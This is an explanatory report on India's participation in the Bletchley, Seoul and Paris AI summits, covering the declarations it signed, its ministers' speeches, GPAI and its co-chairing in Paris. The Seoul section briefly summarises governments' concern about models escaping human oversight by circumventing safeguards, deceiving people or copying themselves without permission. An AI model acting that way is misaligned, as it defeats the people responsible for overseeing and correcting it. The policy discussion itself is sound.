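# India at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits, 2023 to 2025

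## Bletchley Park, November 2023: India signs the first declaration on frontier AI risks

The AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Britain held the first on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The next will be in Geneva in 2027 (Alanoca and Okolo, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, 2026).

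The summit series has no founding treaty, and no organisation runs it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes an ad hoc arrangement in which the host government picks the guests and sets the agenda. The paper points out that this reverses the usual order. For the UN climate conferences, for example, states first agreed a treaty, which created the secretariat that now organises the meetings.

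The summit texts are political statements that impose no legal duty on the governments that sign them. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes international efforts on AI governance to date as limited, non-binding and principles-based, and a global treaty as "a distant dream". A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of what a government wants. In India's case, its minister's speech and the sessions he did and did not attend are at least as informative.

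India came to Bletchley at the end of a busy diplomatic year. It held the 2023 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and had hosted the leaders' summit in New Delhi that September. It had also promoted its digital public infrastructure, the state-backed identity and payment systems that most Indians use, as a model for other developing countries. It was also moving up in the leadership of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental group of 29 members that supports applied AI projects.

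Sources differ on when India became chair of GPAI. Carnegie Endowment (2024) dates India's chairmanship from November 2022, and India's minister spoke at Bletchley as the representative of GPAI's chair. But GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) lists Japan as lead chair for 2023 and India as "Incoming Support Chair", with India due to become lead chair in 2024. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) likewise records participants welcoming India's "upcoming Chairmanship".

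### What the declaration contains

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's first day. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), opens with the benefits of AI. It then turns to familiar concerns about bias, privacy, fairness, transparency and deceptive content, all of which the signatories call "critically important", before addressing the summit's main subject, the risks of frontier AI.

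The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, together with some narrower systems that have dangerous capabilities. People may misuse these models on purpose, or the models may not act as their makers intended, a risk the declaration describes as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories are most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI that amplifies disinformation. They warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

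In the declaration, the signatories resolve to work together through existing international bodies towards safe and human-centred AI, and to intensify their cooperation on frontier AI risks, including at future summits. They also resolve to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and to keep up an inclusive global dialogue. Their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in each country, with tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government.

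The Bletchley Declaration's paragraph on development notes the digital divide and welcomes policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and use AI for sustainable growth. It sets no target and creates no fund. Separately, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme at the summit for work with innovators and institutions in Africa.

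The declaration leaves each country wide discretion. Governments may classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and a second clause in almost the same words allows their policies to differ. The qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, once before the word "act". The signatories also recognise the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, but this does not commit them to pass a law or refrain from passing one.

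The declaration bound India to very little. It has no deadlines, reporting duty or monitoring body. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* calls it "a statement of intent", which seems right. The declaration's firmest language concerns the companies that build frontier models. The signatories say these companies have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing, and none of the developers at the summit was Indian.

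In the one practical undertaking, the countries present, including India, agreed on 2 November to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), an advisory panel with representatives of the attending countries would guide it. This gave India a way to contribute to the scientific work. However, the report would only summarise existing research and would not make policy recommendations.

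Mohanty (2024) argued that India should set up an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models, and wrote that the Bletchley Declaration and the later Seoul ministers' text both endorse the idea of such institutes. This overstates the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "relevant public sector capability" but never mentions an institute. India had no institute when Mohanty was writing, nine months after the summit, but the declaration had not committed it to creating one.

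### What Chandrasekhar said

India sent Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state (a junior rank) for electronics and information technology. EPR Magazine's *India prioritises AI safety in global collaboration at Bletchley Park* (2023) calls his speech in the opening plenary a keynote. The fullest account comes from the news agency ANI, in ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023).

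Chandrasekhar called AI "the next big opportunity" and a "kinetic enabler" of India's digital economy, which he said was growing two and a half to three times as fast as the rest of GDP. He dismissed the slogan "AI for good", asking whether there was an AI for bad. Governments had learned over 10 to 15 years, he said, that "by allowing innovation to get ahead of regulation" they exposed themselves to the toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation now visible on social media. He did not want AI to go the same way, and said platforms and innovators had to be accountable and obey the law. He also credited Prime Minister Narendra Modi with the view that a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, should shape the rules for technology.

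According to a release on the Indian government's AI portal, IndiaAI (2023), the principles he named for AI were "safety & trust for users, and accountability for platforms".

ANI reported beforehand that he would join the first day's session on the misuse of frontier AI, which Canada's innovation minister chaired. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records the session's main finding that models of GPT-4's generation made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to mount cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, and that later models would probably make it easier still. On the second day, by the Indian account, he took part in two ministerial round tables on next steps, where he spoke about a shared understanding of frontier risks and about using AI to improve public services. He met ministers from Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland. He discussed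 "User Harm" again with Viscount Camrose, the British minister for AI, and told Ed Husic, the Australian industry minister, that since the G20 summit the world had increasingly recognised the technological potential of India and the Global South. He also invited every country present to the GPAI meeting in New Delhi that December.

The declaration, which does not mention platforms, is mainly concerned with capabilities that nobody yet fully understands, and its remedy is to test the most powerful models. Chandrasekhar instead emphasized harms that internet users had already suffered, and he wanted companies to be legally accountable for them. ANI's report of his speech does not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

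The Indian release places Chandrasekhar in a discussion of frontier risk, and ANI published only extracts of his remarks, so they don't show that India dismissed the subject. Others at Bletchley shared his priorities. The British chair's summary records a range of views on which risks should come first, and many participants wanted governments to deal with present harms, such as false narratives around elections, at the same time as frontier risks. Chandrasekhar went further than the declaration on regulation. The signatories endorsed "pro-innovation" governance, while he complained that innovation had already outrun regulation once.

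### How much of a seat India had

Critics doubted that countries like India had much influence at the summit. A commentary on LSE's blogs, published around the time of the meeting, argued that representation had never been one of the summit's goals, since the British government had said it would invite only a small number of countries. The commentary also objected that the agenda covered only misuse and loss of control. That objection was too strong, because the official programme, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes a round table on AI in society, with election disruption, bias and global inequality among its topics.

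In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) set a more demanding standard for such meetings in general. They argue that developing countries should help originate agreements, not merely attend on the sidelines or sign texts that others have drafted.

The signatory list is the best evidence against the charge of tokenism. Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed, making nine of the 28 countries even without Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. India was the only one from South Asia. Its signature also helped the hosts. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government boasted that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population. Without India's 1.4 billion people, they would represent less than half, on a rough count.

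India's speaking role supports the same conclusion. The programme reserved part of the opening plenary for "nations at the frontier of AI development", and DatacenterDynamics reported speeches in the first session from the American commerce secretary, the Chinese vice minister Wu Zhaohui and a vice-president of the European Commission. Chandrasekhar addressed the same plenary as these senior officials. But Wu, like Chandrasekhar, claimed to speak for more than his own country. He called for more "representation and voice of developing countries", according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

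India was less visible outside the plenary. None of the eight people who chaired the first day's round tables was Indian, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the only chair from a developing country. The UK government's attendance list, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes some 45 universities, institutes and civil society groups and about 40 companies and industry bodies. None of these is Indian, so India was represented at Bletchley almost entirely by its government.

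The second day is the strongest evidence for the critics. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a small group of leaders and companies, while the other ministers, including Chandrasekhar, held parallel discussions. The leaders' group produced the summit's most operational text, a plan for governments to test new frontier models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the EU. India is not on the list, nor are Brazil, Indonesia or any of the three African signatories.

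That plan includes developing countries as recipients. The participants would "look to support" testing capability in those countries and, where they safely could, would share results with countries where companies deployed the models. Companies were bound to deploy them in India because of its enormous market.

India's absence from the published list does not prove that it missed the closed leaders' meetings, since *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks (2023)* reports that Wu attended them although nobody acknowledged it at the time. The British and Indian accounts do not explain why India was not listed. Britain may not have asked, or India may have been content to send a junior minister. Still, it is fairly clear that India had a real voice in the general conversation but no visible part in the arrangement for testing models, which was the closest the summit came to concrete action.

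### The GPAI declaration in New Delhi

Six weeks later, India hosted GPAI's ministers in New Delhi, where they approved a declaration on 13 December 2023. It was India's first text devoted to AI as a host country. It is no more binding than the Bletchley declaration, and its priorities are closer to Chandrasekhar's. The risks it lists are misinformation, unemployment, lack of transparency and fairness, misuse of personal data and intellectual property, and threats to human rights and democratic values. The list does not include catastrophic harm or loss of control.

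The ministers backed India's plan to spend its year as lead chair supporting projects that widen access to computing power, good datasets, algorithms and software for AI research. The plan is more specific about inclusion than anything in the Bletchley text, because it lists the resources that poorer countries lack. The ministers also made sustainable agriculture a new priority for the group.

GPAI's membership was awkward for India, the host, which wanted to speak for the Global South. Before Bletchley, GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* had listed GPAI, the G7 and the OECD among the forums that exclude the Global South. In New Delhi the ministers promised to pursue a more diverse membership "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries", but set no number or date. They also acknowledged GPAI's contribution to the Bletchley Declaration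 and the G20 leaders' New Delhi declaration, and described both declarations as steps towards trustworthy AI "that supports the good of all", a phrase close to one the signatories had used at Bletchley.

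## From Seoul to the invitation to co-chair, May 2024 to January 2025

South Korea and Britain planned the second summit as a smaller, interim meeting to keep the series going until France could host a full one. A South Korean security official told reporters that the agenda would now cover "innovation and inclusivity" as well as safety, according to Michigan Public's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024). The wider agenda suited India better, but India was less visible in Seoul than it had been at Bletchley six months earlier.

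### Two sessions and two texts

The hosts divided the summit into two sessions. On 21 May 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired an online session for leaders, which lasted less than two hours. The next day ministers met in person in Seoul. Each session produced its own text, and India agreed only to the ministers' text.

The leaders' text is the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), which has an annex on cooperation in the science of AI safety. The EU and ten countries agreed to it: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The ministers' text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), has the support of the EU and 27 countries, including India.

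Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, count nine countries on the leaders' declaration. Their table lists ten, as does *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The essay's main text leaves out South Korea, the host, which probably explains the count of nine. The table covers only the leaders' declaration, so a reader could wrongly conclude that India signed nothing in Seoul.

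Singh and colleagues call India a "notable omission" from the declaration, together with China, Russia, South Africa and Brazil, but do not discuss whether the hosts had invited it. The hosts almost certainly had not. According to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024), South Korea's presidential office said before the summit that the invited leaders were those of the G7 countries, Australia and Singapore, along with the heads of international organisations. Those countries, South Korea and the EU make up the full list on the declaration. The attendance list in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* also matches, except that Australia took part only in the final text. The hosts may have approached India privately, but there is no sign that they did.

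The same ten countries and the EU had agreed the plan for testing frontier models at Bletchley, and they referred back to it in the Seoul annex. The hosts were therefore reconvening a group that India had never joined, rather than dropping India from it. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* is misleading on this point because it describes the leaders' session as convening the same governments as the first summit. The governments were roughly the same as those at Bletchley's small leaders' meeting, but not the same as the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration.

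The ministers' session was broader. China attended, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), but it did not adopt the statement. Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley, did not adopt it either. Eight countries that did, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, are missing from the British government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), so they presumably adopted it without attending. India was by far the most populous country to both attend and sign.

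There is very little evidence of what India did at the Seoul summit. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2025) mentions in a briefing on relations with South Korea that MeitY, the electronics and IT ministry, took part in the ministers' session and in the AI Global Forum, a conference that the South Korean foreign ministry ran alongside that session. The briefing does not name a delegate or report any remarks, and the British list gives only governments and organisations. Japan, by contrast, published a summary of what its vice-minister had said, as the Indian government had done for Rajeev Chandrasekhar after Bletchley. India was holding a general election during the summit, but the official accounts do not connect the election with India's low profile.

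### What India agreed to, and what it stood outside

On safety, the ministers were more specific than the signatories at Bletchley. They named two capabilities that could pose "severe risks". A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorists, who want chemical or biological weapons. Or it might escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. India thus endorsed a far more explicit account of loss of control than appeared in press reports of Chandrasekhar's speech.

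The ministers also discussed risk thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. Thresholds are meant to settle in advance what is too dangerous, so that governments and companies do not argue about it after a worrying test result. The ministers suggested that assessors might consider a model's capabilities and limitations, how well its safeguards resist attack, its foreseeable misuses and the setting in which people use it.

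They did not set any thresholds, but planned to identify them with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. Because this was only an ambition, they could miss the deadline without breaking a promise. India shared in this task and would later co-chair the summit where it was due.

Governments also recognised that they had a role in managing the risks of frontier models within their jurisdictions, and in promoting outside evaluation of dangerous models developed there. India had little to do on the second point in 2024, because the leading developers were elsewhere. The British list of participants again included no Indian company or research institute.

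The parts on innovation and inclusivity are closer to what India had been asking for. The ministers wanted governments to use AI in welfare, education and healthcare through accessible digital services, which is close to India's case for its digital public infrastructure. They wanted small firms, start-ups, universities and individuals to have access to AI resources, much as GPAI's ministers had in New Delhi. They also called for joint research with developing countries, to help them design and develop AI as well as use it. They wanted developing countries to join discussions on governance too.

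The ministers used firmer wording on innovation and inclusivity than on safety. They called themselves "committed" four times: twice on access to AI resources, once on education and once on advances in AI that could help with problems such as climate change and health. On safety, they instead recognised, affirmed, encouraged and planned. Even the firmer passages included no funding or targets, and it is unclear whether India helped draft them.

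India was not part of the plan for an international network on AI safety science, the most practical element of the leaders' text. The leaders wanted to build this network "among key partners", with government-backed safety institutes at its centre. They said it might, for example, share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor harms and safety incidents, create joint tests and set up shared technical resources.

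The ministers' statement gave India a weaker version of this. Countries planned to share best practices and datasets for testing, "as appropriate", and to work together on testing guidelines. They did not commit to exchanging information about models or monitoring incidents together. The ministers also recognised that testing methods have to take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, a point of obvious interest to India, with its many languages.

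India's lack of a safety institute does not fully explain its absence from the network. CSIS identified existing or announced institutes in only five of the ten countries listed on the declaration, and the leaders had also allowed for "other relevant institutions". If the hosts had wanted a larger group, India could have joined on the same terms as the others.

### GPAI's new arrangement with the OECD

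India was a host again six weeks after Seoul, when GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on 3 July 2024. Jitin Prasada, who now held Chandrasekhar's old post, chaired the meeting. According to the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024), the ministers agreed that GPAI would form an "integrated partnership" with the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies. The partnership would keep the GPAI name, include every member of both bodies and combine their expert groups. GPAI's report on the event gives the total membership as 44 countries.

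The phrase "on equal footing" was crucial for India, one of only six members of the new partnership outside the 38-member OECD. The ministers stressed that all members would have an equal part in decisions, whether or not they belonged to the OECD.

The deal also had drawbacks. In December 2023 the ministers had resolved to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". Seven months later they tied GPAI to the OECD, of which India is not a member, and based the partnership on the OECD's recommendation on AI. Developing countries that accepted the recommendation could apply to join, but admission required a consensus of existing members, so any one of them could object. The Indian government presented the outcome as evidence of its "leadership in the global AI discourse", but the deal had done much more to protect India's own position than to help the countries still outside GPAI.

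The ministers' list of risks had also changed since December. It now began with the safety and security of advanced AI systems and their possible malicious use, which the earlier list had not singled out. It also included the lack of a level playing field and the widening digital divide, both familiar Indian concerns. It still did not mention loss of control, although India and several other GPAI members had accepted a detailed description of that risk in Seoul.

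MeitY held a larger two-day conference, the Global IndiaAI Summit, around the GPAI meeting, and about 2,000 people attended. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said that the Global South needed a stronger voice in international discussions of AI, and that governments should work together to prevent "user harms", much the same term that Chandrasekhar had used at Bletchley. The GPAI report, which is the host's own account and has forewords by Indian ministers and officials, records that countries of the Global South appreciated India's role in giving them a voice.

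Prasada wrote in the same report that India had completed six months as GPAI's chair, which supports the later of the two dates given for the start of its term. The members had already elected Serbia to succeed India for 2024–25.

### India's own safety institute

In March 2024 the Indian cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission, a $1.25 billion programme to expand computing power, datasets, skills and start-ups. One of its seven pillars was safe and trusted AI, and India's safety institute was placed under it. On 20 December the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that it had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies about what the institute should do and how it should work (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

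Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for electronics and IT, announced the institute on 30 January 2025, eleven days before the Paris summit opened. The Press Information Bureau's release (2025) describes the institute's method as a "techno-legal approach", Indian officials' term for backing up legal rules with technical tools. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) adds that it would have a hub-and-spoke structure, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects. At the same event, the government announced that Indian developers would have access to more than 18,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

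The date suggests that the government wanted an institute to show in Paris. The summit was probably not the only motive, though, because the government had started consulting before there was any public sign that India would co-chair it.

The institute's focus differed from that of the bodies the leaders had discussed in Seoul. The release lists eight projects, which it describes as work on data privacy and the ethical auditing of algorithms. One, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, concerns machine unlearning, a way of removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The projects address real problems, but these are quite different from finding out whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. More than a year later, the government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described the institute similarly as a network of universities, start-ups,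 companies and public bodies that was still developing tools and frameworks.

### The invitation to Paris

The earliest evidence of India's part in the Paris summit is from December 2024, when the French presidency confirmed that it had invited India, according to IANS's *PM Modi to attend AI Summit in France on Feb 10-11*. This seems to have been an ordinary invitation to attend.

President Emmanuel Macron then mentioned Modi in his New Year speech to French ambassadors. Newsday (2025), carrying an Associated Press report, dates the speech to Monday 6 January. NDTV's *PM Modi To Participate As Co-Chair At AI Summit In France* (2025) gives 11 January, which cannot be right, because NewsDrum's *PM Modi to visit France in February* (2025) had already quoted the speech on the 10th. Macron said that Modi would come to the summit straight after a state visit and that India had "a role to play".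 The news agencies' extracts do not mention a co-chair.

Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025) reports that the French minister Clara Chappaz announced the co-chairmanship on 15 January, after a cabinet meeting. On 24 January Randhir Jaiswal, the spokesperson for India's foreign ministry, confirmed that Macron had invited Modi to co-chair and said, "We have accepted the invitation." France would hardly have announced the co-chairmanship without India's consent, so India had probably agreed privately by mid-January.

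Chappaz spoke less than four weeks before the summit. By then France had chosen three main themes (the environmental cost of AI, AI in the public interest, and more inclusive global governance) and invited almost 1,000 people. Unless the two governments had been working together privately for some time, India became co-chair of a meeting that France had largely planned.

French and Indian officials said little about why France had chosen India as co-chair. Macron said he wanted a dialogue with all the AI powers, and he named the United States, China, India and the Gulf states. That is a reason to have India at the summit, but it applies equally to the others. In a joint statement of 12 February (Embassy of India in Paris, 2025), the two governments presented the summit as a way to build on Bletchley and Seoul, which explains its purpose but not why France chose India.

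Analysts have inferred reasons for the invitation. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gives most weight to the partnership between India and France. In July 2023, Modi was guest of honour at France's Bastille Day celebrations, and MeitY and the French economy ministry signed an agreement to cooperate on AI, high-performance computing and digital public infrastructure. Macron was chief guest at India's Republic Day the following January. Ray also sees regulation growing more similar, since India was considering its own version of the EU's law on competition in digital markets.

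Ray also connects the choice to the Global South, whose representation at Bletchley critics had called symbolic. In Ray's view, India's co-chairmanship showed that developing countries could be "architects" of the emerging order. This fits France's theme of inclusive governance, though Ray was writing after the summit and described the effect of the choice more than France's motive.

The third explanation is a shared interest in technological independence. Pouget (2024) argued in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France wanted a "third way" between the United States and China, based on open AI development. An influential French commission had largely dismissed frontier risks as hype and suspected that rules to address them would protect the dominant American companies. Pouget thought France would need a coalition to make this case and would have to convince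 other countries that it was not just protecting its own AI companies. He also noted that India and China found France more reliable and "less judgmental" than Washington or Brussels. He wrote six months before the announcement and did not predict it, but India was an obvious candidate for the coalition he described.

The bilateral partnership is the best-supported explanation, because the visits and the digital agreement all came before the invitation. On its own, though, it would explain almost any joint French and Indian project. The other two explanations better account for why France wanted a partner at this particular summit, and India fitted both as a large developing country with technological ambitions. India's record at the earlier summits cannot have counted for much, because it had taken no visible part in the leaders' work at Bletchley or Seoul, and there is almost no public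 record of its delegate to the Seoul ministers' session.

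## Paris, February 2025: what India did as co-chair and what it signed

The Paris summit was held at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025, with a day of conferences and round tables followed by a session for leaders. Five working groups had spent months preparing it. They covered public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, issued beforehand by the French organisers, India belonged to all five groups and to the steering committee above them, and co-chaired the governance group.

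Most of these seats were not unusual. The steering committee had representatives of some 40 countries and international institutions. Australia also sat on it and took part in the working groups, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. French envoys led the groups, under Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot. Other than Modi's place beside Macron at the summit, only India's role in the governance group clearly distinguished it from other participants.

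### The governance group

The group's co-chairs were Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official who also ran the IndiaAI Mission, and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months.

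Seven months before the summit was July 2024, half a year before France announced India's co-chairmanship. The two governments may therefore have been working together before the announcement. But neither the statement nor the press kit gives the date of Singh's appointment, so he may instead have joined a group that Verdier had started.

The group tried to agree on what needed governing before anyone designed an institution to do it. Its members mapped the issues to find gaps and overlaps. Most of the issues fell under the five headings of the OECD's recommendation on AI: inclusive growth, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. GPAI had accepted that recommendation as its basis in July 2024.

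The group then added newer concerns, including linguistic and cultural diversity, the structure of the AI market and access to AI resources. It also gave weight to public infrastructure, open standards and the spread of skills, which it called "enablers for progress". The co-chairs considered these "just as important for good collective governance as texts or commitments", a view that fits well with India's promotion of its digital public infrastructure.

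The group agreed from the outset that governance could include codes of conduct, voluntary commitments, open standards and the sharing of good practice, as well as regulation. This broad definition probably helped keep governments and companies with very different views of regulation involved. It also made agreement easier, because a government could accept the whole map without accepting any new rule. Rajeev Chandrasekhar had taken a harder line on regulation at Bletchley.

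The group made less progress on how countries' standards and policies could work together, and on how to reconcile international law with national or regional preferences. Singh and Verdier call these discussions important but "inconclusive". These questions were also the hardest part of the task. For example, two countries may both want AI to be transparent but require different things of a company that operates in both.

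The co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, added their own conclusion. They thought the range of issues called for designing an AI governance system, although they admitted that the group had not "properly debated" the question. An Indian official therefore endorsed the idea, but the co-chairs do not describe what the system would look like or who would run it.

The group also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, based on what the organisations behind them said about their own work. The rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to check these claims. They left it with the group's members, the organisations concerned and the officials implementing the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024. Their caution is understandable, but they could have published the review with a warning that the claims were unchecked.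 Outsiders have to judge seven months of work from a statement of under a thousand words, which the website Asians in Tech reproduces.

### The Paris Statement and its drafts

The summit's main text is the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Like the Bletchley and Seoul texts, it is not binding, and it covers only civil uses of AI. It has six priorities:

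- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation, without concentration of the market
- good effects on work and sustainable growth
- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- better coordination of international governance

To deliver these, the signatories announced a platform for public interest AI. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and supported a network of observatories on AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed the Global Digital Compact's commitments to begin a global dialogue on AI governance and set up an independent scientific panel.

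The Paris Statement gives development much more prominence than the Bletchley Declaration did. It lists access first among its priorities, and its second paragraph stresses the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Statement sets no targets, however. Its closing list of future events includes meetings in Kigali and Thailand but not a summit in India.

The text hardly changed in the last two weeks. Transformer's *Leaked* contains a draft of 30 January that is almost identical to the final version and already names India beside France at the top. The main change was to a sentence on governance. In the January draft, the signatories "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums on AI governance. The draft of 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the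 Planet* (2025), replaces this with "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." The final text returns to taking note of discussions elsewhere.

EU governments had already approved a version by then. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that they discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, received a "final version" on 4 February and finished voting for it on 6 February. The draft of 7 February lists only a minor update to the title, so the version they approved almost certainly included the sentence on mapping. The published documents do not identify who asked for its removal. The Paris Statement does not mention the map, which was the main product of the group that India co-chaired.

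The number of signatories depends on the list. The first French release numbers 58 countries but names Estonia twice, so it has 57. It also lists 15 organisations, including the UN and the AI company Hugging Face. The copy that Canada's Prime Minister published names Estonia once and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The Wire gives 61 countries, perhaps because others signed later or because the count includes organisations. KrASIA mistakenly gives more than 100, which was the number of countries with participants at the summit.

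On the Canadian list, 22 of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration also signed in Paris. Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey did not. China and Brazil, which had not adopted the ministers' statement in Seoul, signed. So did seven African countries, compared with three at Bletchley. India was again the only signatory from South Asia.

### The public interest platform and Current AI

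The platform was the Paris Statement's most concrete promise. It would support shared resources such as datasets, open models, computing power and auditing tools, and connect projects that governments and private groups were running separately. A footnote in the French release names nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Italy reserved its decision on joining in the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) because "there are not enough details about it available to date".

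The platform seems to have become Current AI, a foundation that Martin Tisné, the French envoy for public interest AI, launched on 11 February. Kahn's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) had reported the plan a day earlier. Current AI's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), describes a $400 million investment from the French government, other governments, foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce. The money was to pay for better access to data, open-source tools and ways of measuring AI's social and environmental effects.

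India's part in Current AI is doubtful. Current AI's release also lists nine partner countries, but with Switzerland in place of India. India, Switzerland and the other eight countries all adopted a charter on public interest AI the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*. The charter calls for openness, accountability, good public data and smaller, more local models that use fewer resources.

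India most likely supported the idea of the platform but had not joined Current AI itself by the launch. It is therefore safer to call India a founding member of the platform, as the Paris Statement does, than a backer of the $400 million fund. There is no sign that India contributed money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, still put the commitments at $400 million in July 2026 and named France, DeepMind and Salesforce as backers.

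### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain attended the summit but did not sign the Paris Statement. Washington gave no immediate reason, Reuters reported. The most specific explanation comes from an unnamed official quoted by the Financial Times. According to The Wire's summary, the official said the Americans disagreed with the wording on international collaboration and multilateralism. This explanation rests on one anonymous source, but it is plausible given Vice-President JD Vance's speech in Paris, in which he said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it. VOV World treats that remark as the reason for the refusal, although the words it quotes do not refer to the Paris Statement.

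The refusal followed a warning from Transformer, which said when it published the January draft that the emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability might put off the Trump administration. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI safety institute, told Transformer that if the Americans did not sign, Britain should "strongly consider" declining too.

The British government said it had been unable to agree on every part of the text and would sign only what was in the national interest. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* reports that a spokesperson also cited concerns about national security and "global governance", while the minister Alex Norris denied that Britain was siding with the United States. Britain objected that the text was too vague about governance and avoided the harder questions about security. If the anonymous account of the American position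 is right, the two governments had nearly opposite objections, and the co-chairs could hardly have satisfied both with small changes to the wording.

The refusals undermined France and India's claim to a common position. The signatories had promised to coordinate international governance without the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, or the United Kingdom, which had started the summits. India's position was particularly awkward because it had co-chaired a summit whose declaration China supported and the United States rejected. In his speech as co-chair, Modi nevertheless called for common governance and standards, which put him closer to Macron and the EU than to Vance.

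### The complaint that Paris sidelined safety

The Paris Statement has one short paragraph on trust and safety. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments that came out of them, and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the text. The statement does not mention AI escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons, although India had signed descriptions of both dangers in Seoul nine months earlier.

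The Paris Statement also contains none of the risk-threshold proposals the Seoul ministers had hoped to have ready, and sets no new date for them. As co-chair, India shares responsibility with France for the lapse, even if it did not set the agenda.

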